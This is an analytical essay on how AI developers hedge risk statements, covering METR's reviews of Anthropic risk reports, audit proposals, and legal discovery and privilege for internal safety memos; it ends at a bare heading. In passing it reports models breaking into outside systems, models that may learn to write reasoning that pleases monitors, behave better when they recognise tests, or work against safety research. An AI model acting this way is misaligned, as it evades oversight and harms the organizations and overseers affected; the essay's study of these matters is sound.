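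The amount of uncertainty can change what a reader should do even when the best estimate stays the same. The earlier precaution costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100. If the reader is sure that the risk is 5%, the precaution isn't worth buying, and further tests would waste money. If the reader instead thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the risk is 20% and otherwise no risk, the average is still 5%, but a test that settled the matter would let the reader buy the precaution only when needed. The reader would then spend 2.5 on average instead of facing an expected loss of 5, so the test is worth up to 2.5. The phrase "with some uncertainty" fits both cases, so a reader can't tell from it whether to pay for a test.

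Anthropic explains why it gives no figure for the danger that AI will automate research and speed up its own development. The August report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, says that the probabilities are hard to assess and that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". The company is much more exact about what its models can do. Model 2 solved 62.8% of an internal test built from past research problems, and the company thinks a model able to replace its whole research staff would score about 85%.

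A defensive author would produce this pattern, but so would an honest one if ability were easy to measure and danger weren't. Anthropic says it has not reached the threshold here, a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automation, but that is open to dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was low but finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold.

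The same August report gives probabilities for a danger at least as hard to measure. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic breaks the threat of new biological or chemical weapons into three steps. It estimates a 1% to 10% chance that any given threat actor tries to develop one, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and, once the weapon exists, a 5% to 20% chance per decade that somebody uses it, deliberately or by accident.

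Multiplying the three low figures gives 1 in 200,000 per threat actor, and multiplying the three high ones gives 1 in 500. With ten actors, the total ranges from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which are the low and high estimates Mowshowitz reports.

Some decisions are still the same anywhere in a range that wide. Anthropic notes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected losses, and it thinks these weapons could do at least ten times as much damage. If the expected loss from the COVID-sized risk is $200 billion a year, the event itself would cost $20 trillion, and one ten times as damaging would cost $200 trillion. At 1 in 50 per decade, or 0.2% a year, the expected loss from the larger event is $400 billion a year. At 1 in 20,000 per decade, it is $1 billion a year. A public program that halved the danger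 would be worth $100 million a year at either end of the range, but it would be worth $50 billion a year only toward the upper end.

Mowshowitz thinks the figures are too low. He expects large states would attempt such weapons more often if they believed they could succeed, and he considers the estimate for use "crazy low", given the history of accidents. He also objects to treating the top of the range as the cautious estimate, because the whole model might be wrong. These disagreements are useful because someone with better information about laboratory accidents could correct that step and recalculate. But when he disputes the "low" rating for misalignment, he can only offer "medium", which is no better defined.

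The figures describe how likely such a catastrophe is, but Anthropic still states the risk from its own models in words. A regulator deciding whether to restrict a particular model would need to know how much that model raises the probability at each step.

### Four companies on one danger

Chemical and biological weapons are also the easiest danger to compare across companies, because all four of the largest American developers wrote about them within a few months in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI acted because they were unsure, as described above. In August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for help with such weapons. Google sets that level below the dangerous ability itself, and a model that reaches it needs closer assessment and a response plan.

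Meta wrote the least informative statement of the four. In the April card for Llama 4, it said it had used expert-designed tests to assess whether the model could meaningfully help people carry out chemical or biological attacks, but it did not give the results there. Llama 4 was weaker than some of its rivals, so the results may have been reassuring, but if so, they should have been easy to publish.

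None of the four companies gave a probability that its model would contribute to an attack, but three connected their uncertainty to a next step. Sentences that a lawyer might call equally cautious therefore differed a good deal in what readers could do with them. All of these documents are more than a year old, and each company has since released much stronger models.

Two system cards from September 2026 also differ in how they describe cybersecurity risk. OpenAI tied GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating to stronger protections. In the summary of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber abilities of any models it had released. That comparison with earlier models helps a customer choosing between them more than it helps someone deciding how much protection is enough.

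An outside body can make companies easier to compare by applying one method to all of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* did this for AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But METR wrote the assessment, so it can't show how candidly each company would have described the same danger.

### What researchers have counted

Studies of large numbers of AI documents have mostly measured what is missing. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analyzed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and checked which standard sections were filled in. Developers completed the training section most consistently and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. Most of these developers were not large companies at serious risk of being sued over a catastrophe, so their neglect of the limitations section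 suggests that people leave out bad news, or skip dull work, for ordinary reasons as well as legal ones.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores major developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose their data sources or how they test for harm. The average score was 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed many of the indicators and some of the companies between those years, so the fall doesn't measure a change in candor alone.

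Neither project measures hedging. A company could earn credit for describing a risk in a sentence no reader could act on, and lose credit for omitting something harmless. No published study seems to have coded the wording of risks in system cards across companies and years, as accounting researchers have done for annual reports.

Such a study wouldn't be very difficult. Two people could independently score each risk statement on the five questions, then compare the scores for risks that carry different legal exposure. Until somebody does this, claims that system cards have become vaguer, or that one company hedges more than another, depend on hand-picked examples.

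### How well blame explains the wording

Some of the wording fits the theory of blame avoidance. Anthropic called a risk "very low" while also saying that it had grown. The company published exact test scores but no probability that its models would cause a catastrophe. Raising a rating by one undefined step is also an easy way to guard against blame whether or not harm follows, like the hedge in the earlier model of the author's choice.

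Mowshowitz noticed another defensive phrase in the report's account of a training error. Because of a bug, Anthropic briefly trained a model to imitate bad behavior that it was only supposed to report. Anthropic said it restarted training from before the error "out of an abundance of caution". He thinks the phrase usually implies that a precaution is expensive and perhaps silly, but that the speaker would be blamed for skipping it. He thought restarting was plainly the right decision and would have preferred Anthropic to say so.

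But the August report contains much that an author trying only to avoid blame would have left out. Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in its contractor safeguards. It also admitted that it had repeatedly let its models' written reasoning affect their rewards in training. Developers read that reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write what its monitors want to see. Anthropic's estimates of how often this happened range from 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview. The company also disclosed that it had again trained models on transcripts of misbehavior that it had meant to exclude.

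In February, when the contractor gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk of known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible. In August it raised its rating of the February risk to low, an admission that could help someone suing the company. Mowshowitz, who had been skeptical of the risk reports, writes that Anthropic "did not have to disclose" much of this. He calls the report a moderately positive surprise, provided the company isn't silently omitting the worst.

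He is much less impressed by its conclusions. He expected stronger arguments for low risk, and reading them made him slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he assumes the company published the best it had. His main objection is to the list of eight ways misalignment might lead to catastrophe. He argues that dealing with eight foreseen dangers gives little assurance about an unforeseen one, particularly when the authors wrote the list and the answers to it together. He is inclined to call the risk "medium", though he agrees that catastrophe in the near term is unlikely.

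A company can easily be candid about its failures and still be vague about probabilities, because someone else might reveal the failures first, whereas the company would have to defend its probability judgments after a disaster. The rulings in the Alphabet and Facebook cases, and the prospectus that Anthropic filed ten weeks after the report, also give Anthropic a legal motive to disclose embarrassing facts, but no evidence shows that this was its actual motive.

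The timing of the new rating doesn't settle the question either, because the hacking incidents were both a scandal and new evidence.

The best direct evidence about motive comes from an AI model's review of a draft. Before publishing, Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it check whether the draft misrepresented what the company knew. According to The Next Web, the model's review described the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. If that is accurate, "low" may have been a word that both sides could accept. Disagreement is a more ordinary explanation for vague wording than fear of a lawsuit, although a company could avoid the vagueness by publishing the spread of its experts' estimates.

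The model's review also called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". It objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave, when the company could have published a version without the sensitive details. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and printed them, but did not restore the incident. A model reviewing its own developer's safety case is hardly independent, and 24 minutes of work can't replace an outside audit. Still, by printing the criticisms, Anthropic gave readers a specific reason to think the public version was more reassuring than the private one.

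## What outside evaluators found when they checked the claims

METR reviewed Anthropic's arguments about catastrophic risk at least five times between October 2025 and November 2026. Each time, it accepted the company's overall rating but questioned some of the reasoning. Its criticisms show how much evidence supported each rating, which readers couldn't have learned from words like "very low".

### The reviews of October 2025 and March 2026

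The first review covered the pilot report by Bowman and colleagues, who rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low. Their general reasons were that the models made too many mistakes on long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide their reasoning during such tasks, and were unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the evaluators the full report, an internal critique of it and samples of test data. The evaluators also listed the assumptions their assessment depended on and asked Anthropic to confirm each one. They planned to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had completed only one interview when they published the review.

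One of Anthropic's answers would have been more accurate with a hedge. The company had said that training put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR agreed with the rating and thought the evidence as a whole was rigorous enough to support it. It still listed nine minor issues and three significant ones, meaning problems that add real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the conclusion. An earlier draft had listed seventeen minor and six significant issues, some of which Anthropic fixed before publication. METR also asked Anthropic to say which evidence was critical, so that readers would know what finding would change the conclusion.

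In March 2026 METR reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which had almost the same rating. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR again agreed with the rating but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It mainly doubted the tests of whether the model behaves as intended. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, and METR knew of some mild misbehavior that the tests had missed. It said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

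### A correct rating with weak support

The May 2026 review covered a different danger, that AI might automate scientific research and so speed up the development of dangerous technology, including more powerful AI. In its February risk report, Anthropic had rated the catastrophic risk of this from Opus 4.6 and weaker models as very low. METR received the public report and a private supplement, which contained an internal review, some results from Anthropic's monitoring of whether research was speeding up, and the questions from a staff survey.

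Anthropic's argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of the company's automated tests that they no longer showed how close the model was to the danger threshold. The crucial question was whether, with modest improvements to the software around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the most reassuring answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

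All 16 employees would choose that answer whether they privately put the chance at 40% or at 0.5%. A reader who would take precautions against any risk above 10% therefore couldn't use the survey results to decide whether to act.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had lowered their view of the model on reflection. It then wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR said it would be more accurate to report that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

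METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, though METR read only summaries of the exchanges. Even a gentle follow-up can bias a survey if it goes only to people with worrying answers. If two employees sound too worried because they misread the question, and two others sound too calm for the same reason, the company will correct only the first two.

The wording also pointed employees toward a reassuring result. The survey opened by calling itself a main input on ruling the threshold "out or in", and a label above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". After running randomized trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, METR had learned to distrust such self-reports, so it doubted that employees could judge this well under any wording. The malpractice surveys had a similar weakness.

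METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. Progress could still accelerate enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people only chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public reports, months after release, that the model had automated a key field. With only Anthropic's report as evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

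Anthropic's rating was therefore probably right, but the report served its readers poorly because most of the evidence that justified the rating came later and from other sources. Suppose a reader in February starts with a 10% suspicion that the model has crossed the threshold, and that a survey this blunt would give a clean result 95% of the time for a model below the threshold and 60% of the time for a model above it. The clean result lowers the reader's suspicion only to about 6.6%. Suppose also that months of public use would pass without reports of automated research 95% of the time if the model is below the threshold and 10% of the time if it is above. That record lowers the suspicion to about 0.7%. A reader who takes precautions whenever the suspicion exceeds 2% should have taken them in February and could have dropped them by May.

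A company that keeps a model for its own use will never have a public record to rely on. It might also run the same survey on a more dangerous model and get the same clean result, which would mislead readers who trusted the method because its first result was correct.

Fear of blame is a poor explanation for these faults. A defensive author would have hedged the survey result, but Anthropic wrote "none" when the true answer was "none, except for one person who didn't say", which made the company easier to criticize. Haste and a preference for a tidy result seem more likely. METR published a second version of its review to account for a correction Anthropic was expected to make to the sentence, but told readers to rely on the original version.

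### What Anthropic wrote in private

METR published two reviews of the August 2026 risk report, based on very different amounts of access. The first covered the section in which Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Reviewers who see only a company's own report can find gaps in its argument but are unlikely to find facts the company left out.

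The second review, in November, covered automated research. METR had the private version of the report and a lot of other non-public data. It accepted the low rating but thought the models might already have doubled the pace of AI progress, which was Anthropic's threshold.

This review made it possible to compare Anthropic's public and private reports. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version's central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told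 readers more than "less than two".

The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out the doubt, so in this case the company hedged less in public than in private. Trade secrecy doesn't explain the omission well, since a competitor would learn almost nothing from hearing that the factor might exceed two. The writers may have been shortening a complicated passage, or they may have preferred not to raise whether the company had crossed its own threshold. Either way, a reader of the public version would think the matter was settled, although the company's own staff didn't think so.

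METR then made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Brinsa, most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They also thought, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase.

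If the pace doubled, an increase of 100%, AI would account for 80 percentage points of that, or a factor of 1.8. If the pace tripled, AI's factor would be 2.6, and if it rose by only 30%, 1.24. This rough calculation shows why METR could think it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the line but not be sure. METR hedged its estimate heavily, but readers can tell how far off its best guess might be and in which direction.

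Anthropic's employees were much less reliable judges of the overall pace. In informal polls in October, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, because someone who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run, and many of the extra experiments may produce nothing useful.

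### What outsiders can reproduce

METR's conclusions depended heavily on material that only Anthropic could provide. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, asked how much an outsider could check without such help. Their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

The evaluators found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest test scores in the card. Some scores depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods, and others need very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. The scores may still be right, but a buyer who gets a lower score can't tell whether Anthropic overstated the result or the buyer ran a different test.

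The card also describes a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without notifying the user. An outsider who tested the model on those tasks might unknowingly measure the reduced performance instead of the model's full ability.

Simula was more critical of how the card presented bad news. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that, in tests, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to work against safety research. The model had also become worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it read and at handling self-harm. Anthropic disclosed all this but gave it little prominence under a reassuring headline. The researchers called this the clearest sign that the card presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

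A company can protect itself this way without hedging any sentence. If someone later complains, it can point to the page where it disclosed the problem, although most readers will remember only the summary. Ordinary marketing would produce the same arrangement, so it is weak evidence of motive. But a study of individual sentences would miss this way a card can mislead.

Simula found similar setbacks in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and considered the pattern common across the industry. It judged Anthropic more open than OpenAI and Google about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test answers during training. But Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated data.

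### Whether to publish evidence before auditing claims

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argued for independent audits as one response to these problems in *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January. They argue that publishing more information can't create well-founded trust alone, because companies have good reasons to keep many details confidential and the rest often takes an expert to interpret. Banks and manufacturers have the same problem, and they let independent auditors examine private records and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

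One proposal for auditing AI companies sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, described in the proposal as the best current practice in AI, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. Audit findings would also lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true, since a model can change within days.

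Ajeya Cotra, who worked on one of METR's investigations, thinks the discussion of auditing is premature. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove. There are also no settled methods for measuring the danger. Cotra thinks the field first needs much more concrete evidence, both from the companies and from outside investigators who publish as much of their findings as they can.

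Cotra gives three reasons for publishing the evidence behind an evaluator's verdict. Companies can learn from one another's safety work, which they find hard to share privately with competitors. Scientists with no financial interest in faster progress can join the argument about standards. Readers can also judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

Cotra's example is METR's August 2026 investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing website Hugging Face. AI systems acted against their developers' intentions in a series of incidents that summer, and OpenAI and Anthropic both later reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. METR published its evidence and an appendix on its methods, but not its code or prompts. Cotra tells careful readers that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine." Cotra is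 praising a report they helped write, but readers can test the claim by disputing the report's interpretation.

Whether auditors can check a claim depends on how precise it is, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. No auditor can verify that a risk is "low" if nobody has defined the word. But METR could show that Anthropic had misreported its survey, because that claim concerned 16 people and one question. Auditors can check narrow claims like this now, while researchers work out how to measure the larger dangers.

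For the November assessment, METR had the deep access that Brundage and colleagues recommend, and it produced a better estimate than the public could have. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't form their own view as Cotra wants. METR printed a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

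Outside scrutiny can also turn up evidence before an evaluator reaches a verdict. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering records to send to METR, the company discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, and that it found a fourth case among them. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

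### Whether evaluators hedge too

An evaluator can be blamed for a reassuring verdict that turns out wrong, and it may lose access if a company finds its verdicts too harsh. METR has repeatedly found that the conclusion is right but the argument has problems, which would suit an evaluator worried about both. METR can point to its criticisms if a catastrophe happens and to its correct judgment of the risk if none does.

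METR's wording has some of the same weaknesses as Anthropic's. In its October 2025 review, METR called the sabotage risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body. Less than a year later, Anthropic treated a move from "very low" to "low" as an increase in risk. Neither that review nor the one in May gives a probability of catastrophe.

But an honest evaluator would reach the same verdict whenever a company had a safe model and a weak argument for its safety, and the rest of METR's writing doesn't look very defensive. METR identified the faulty survey option and proposed replacing it with "<1% chance". It sorted its objections by whether they threatened the conclusion. It said outright that Anthropic's report alone would probably not have persuaded it, and in November it disputed Anthropic's claim to be below the company's own threshold. An evaluator that cared only about keeping its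 access would have avoided most of this.

The company's control over publication is a more serious concern. Besides its reviews, METR (2026) wrote a summary of its Claude Mythos 5.1 tests for the model's system card, and the terms for that summary were different again.

| Published | What Anthropic could do to the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Review it before publication, under a confidentiality agreement | Anthropic made no changes |
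| May 2026 | Redact it or veto publication | Anthropic made no redactions |
| September 2026, card summary | Review and edit it | METR approved the final wording |
| October 2026 | Redact it or veto publication | Anthropic made no redactions, and METR made minor changes after feedback |
| November 2026, assessment | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

Nothing suggests that Anthropic used its veto. In May it let METR tell people throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if none appeared. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues said that they had not changed any conclusions during Anthropic's review of their text. But an unused veto can still influence reviewers, who may soften a first draft to avoid a dispute and leave no record of the change.

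The card summary is harder to interpret because readers can't tell which words came from Anthropic, though METR wrote the first draft and approved the final version.

The terms of outside evaluation improved in October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its results. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto its findings.

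Anthropic can still redact confidential information. Redaction is better for readers than a veto, because METR may disclose that redactions happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic said the November redactions removed information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is credible for material about how a company speeds up its research, and METR had found Anthropic's much smaller redactions in 2025 reasonable. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

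Money and personal ties could also influence an evaluator. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a great deal. It has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Holden Karnofsky, who helped write the pilot report that METR reviewed in 2025, used to run a foundation that funded the organization METR grew out of. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

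Gyges is right that METR wouldn't meet the independence standards for financial auditors, but it goes too far to conclude that METR provides no meaningful check. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its account of its own training, and METR's request for records led to the discovery of a fourth break-in. Neither example shows what METR would do if it concluded that a model was too dangerous to release and expected to lose its access for saying so.

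Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend financially on a company they evaluate. But it will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and Accenture is already the biggest user of Anthropic's coding tool among its customers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, but that neither source exists yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that there are no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

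Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Paying evaluators from a pooled fund would stop a company from withholding payment to punish an unwelcome verdict. The company could still retaliate by ending the evaluator's access, unless a law required it to let evaluators in.

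## What is written inside companies, and who may later read it

METR could compare Anthropic's public and private reports because Anthropic let it see both. But courts and government agencies can order a company to hand over internal documents, including safety memos meant for only a few colleagues.

### How a warning reaches the person who decides

Suppose an engineer finds that a monitoring tool misses some kinds of misbehavior by a new model. The engineer tells a manager there is a 20% chance of serious damage and recommends delaying the release. The manager, who has a dozen reports to summarize, writes that monitoring carries "some residual risk". A company lawyer worries about how the summary would look in court and suggests a phone call instead. On the call, the executive in charge hears that the team has a few concerns and is working on them, and the release goes ahead.

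Nobody in this invented example lies, but the executive never hears the estimate or the recommendation. If the threshold for a delay is 10%, as in the earlier examples, the engineer's 20% estimate would have justified waiting. Everyone also acted for a respectable reason. Summaries have to leave things out, calls are quick, and a lawyer may be right to object when an engineer calls something "illegal" without knowing the law.

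OpenAI's public *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) describes part of how the company handles internal warnings. It tells employees to take concerns to a manager, human resources, the legal department or an anonymous hotline. Dedicated staff investigate suspected violations of law or company policy, and some categories go directly to the board's audit committee. Concerns about business decisions, including product launches, go to the teams responsible for the subject. The people planning a launch may therefore be the ones who judge an employee's warning that it is too risky.

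OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) encourages employees to report possible violations and anything that could create a serious health or safety risk to customers or society. OpenAI also asks them not to investigate on their own, since that could compromise the company's inquiry. The request is reasonable, but employees may then have less evidence, which can make their memos vaguer.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticizes OpenAI for running its reporting channels through its legal team, which would have to defend the company if a concern became a lawsuit. Company lawyers owe their duty to the company, not to the employee or the public. They may still serve the company best by getting a dangerous problem fixed. Employees can also report concerns to a manager rather than the legal team.

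A committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, governs the company's safety and security practices. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when making safety decisions. OpenAI accepted that duty when the attorneys general of California and Delaware let it restructure. The duty does little good if the directors hear only that a team has "a few concerns".

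### How outsiders obtain internal documents

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other during discovery, the stage before trial when they exchange evidence. Under the federal rules, a request can cover anything relevant to the case that isn't privileged, including emails, chat messages and drafts, provided the burden is proportionate. Lawyers can also question employees under oath. A judge may keep the material confidential at first, but the public often sees it once someone quotes it in a filing or at trial.

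Agencies can request a company's internal documents before anyone has sued. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, can send a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, while it is deciding whether a company has broken the law. The company can ask the FTC to narrow the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The law limits what the FTC can publish from these documents, but the FTC can use them as evidence if it sues.

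A company that expects a lawsuit has a duty to keep relevant documents. In August 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into the website Hugging Face, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything connected with the incident, including "any concerns, complaints, or recommendations" about additional safeguards for testing models. If an engineer had asked in writing for more human monitoring months earlier, the attorneys general might want to read that request. They warned that a court could penalize the company for losing such material, and demanded that it not punish lawful whistleblowers.

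### What legal privilege protects

Legal privilege prevents others from demanding certain documents or using them as evidence. Its best-known form protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied it to a drug company whose lawyers had sent managers questionnaires about payments to foreign officials. The tax authorities couldn't demand the answers, but they could question the managers about the payments, because the privilege protects communications and not the underlying facts.

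For a safety memo, the usual results in American courts are roughly these:

| Document | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| An engineer's report of a failed test to a manager | Not privileged |
| The same report with a lawyer copied | Usually not privileged |
| The engineer's request for legal advice about the test | Privileged, although the test result is not |
| An inquiry that lawyers run because they expect a lawsuit | Largely protected, but the other side may get some facts if it shows a strong need |
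| Messages that use a lawyer's help to commit or hide a fraud | Not protected |

Courts look at why people wrote a memo to decide whether it is privileged, so writing "privileged" at the top doesn't make it so. The difficult cases involve documents with two purposes, such as a risk assessment that a lawyer edited for both accuracy and legal exposure. Many courts ask which purpose was the main one.

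Seeking legal privilege for a warning can weaken it, whether or not a court later upholds the privilege. An employee who hopes to protect a memo may send it through the legal department, where someone whose job is to limit liability can change it before an executive sees it. But privilege also lets employees ask a lawyer frankly whether a failed test triggers a reporting duty.

### The investigations and lawsuits of 2026

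On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long. An agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Requesting documents on both safeguards and marketing lets investigators compare what staff knew with what the company told customers.

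Twelve days later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that people at other AI companies received similar demands. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. The testimony matters to people who write warnings because investigators can also learn about a warning given in a meeting instead of on paper. They can ask everyone who attended what they heard, though their memories may differ.

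*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, an evaluator. The FTC plans to request information from METR, so a company's frank answer to the evaluator could reach the government through METR's files. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) argues that an evaluation then "stops being reassurance and becomes a record". That could make companies more guarded with evaluators, although nobody has shown that it has.

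Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day the FTC sent its first demands. They allege that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They sued under consumer protection laws, an approach that had already won $942 million from Meta. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will keep adding safeguards.

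These lawsuits followed others. Florida sued in June, and several more states subpoenaed the company over users' safety that month, according to AP's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). Most of the cases concern harm to individual users, not the catastrophic risks that system cards and risk reports cover. But some safety teams may work on both, so discovery could still reach them.

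### Meta's lawyers and its safety research

In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified before a US Senate subcommittee about the company's virtual reality products. They said that Meta's lawyers had screened, altered and sometimes blocked research on harm to children. After a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal studies in 2021, Meta's legal staff suggested ways to reduce the risk of researching sensitive subjects, according to documents that current and former employees gave to Congress and that The Washington Post reported on. The staff suggested that researchers could involve lawyers so that attorney-client privilege would cover their work, or describe their findings more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal".

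Meta denied suppressing research. It said critics had picked out a few documents to support a false story, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies related to virtual reality since 2022, some of them about young people's safety. That number is good evidence against a general ban on such research, but it doesn't show what lawyers did to the findings.

The reported advice is more direct evidence of motive than the wording of a finished document. A researcher who followed it would write a defensive hedge, and a manager reading the report could not tell that a clearer version had been possible. Advice to avoid the word "illegal" could be innocent, since legality is a question for lawyers and a researcher can leave the word out while still reporting how many children were harmed and how badly. That explanation does not apply to advice to be vague about the harm itself.

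A month after the hearing, a judge in the District of Columbia ruled that attorney-client privilege didn't protect certain messages in which Meta's lawyers had advised researchers about findings on teenagers' mental health. The judge relied on the crime-fraud exception. Meta called the discussions routine and said that nobody had destroyed any findings. The ruling didn't decide whether Meta had broken the law, and it concerned social media, not AI models.

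### Warnings at OpenAI that surfaced in disputes

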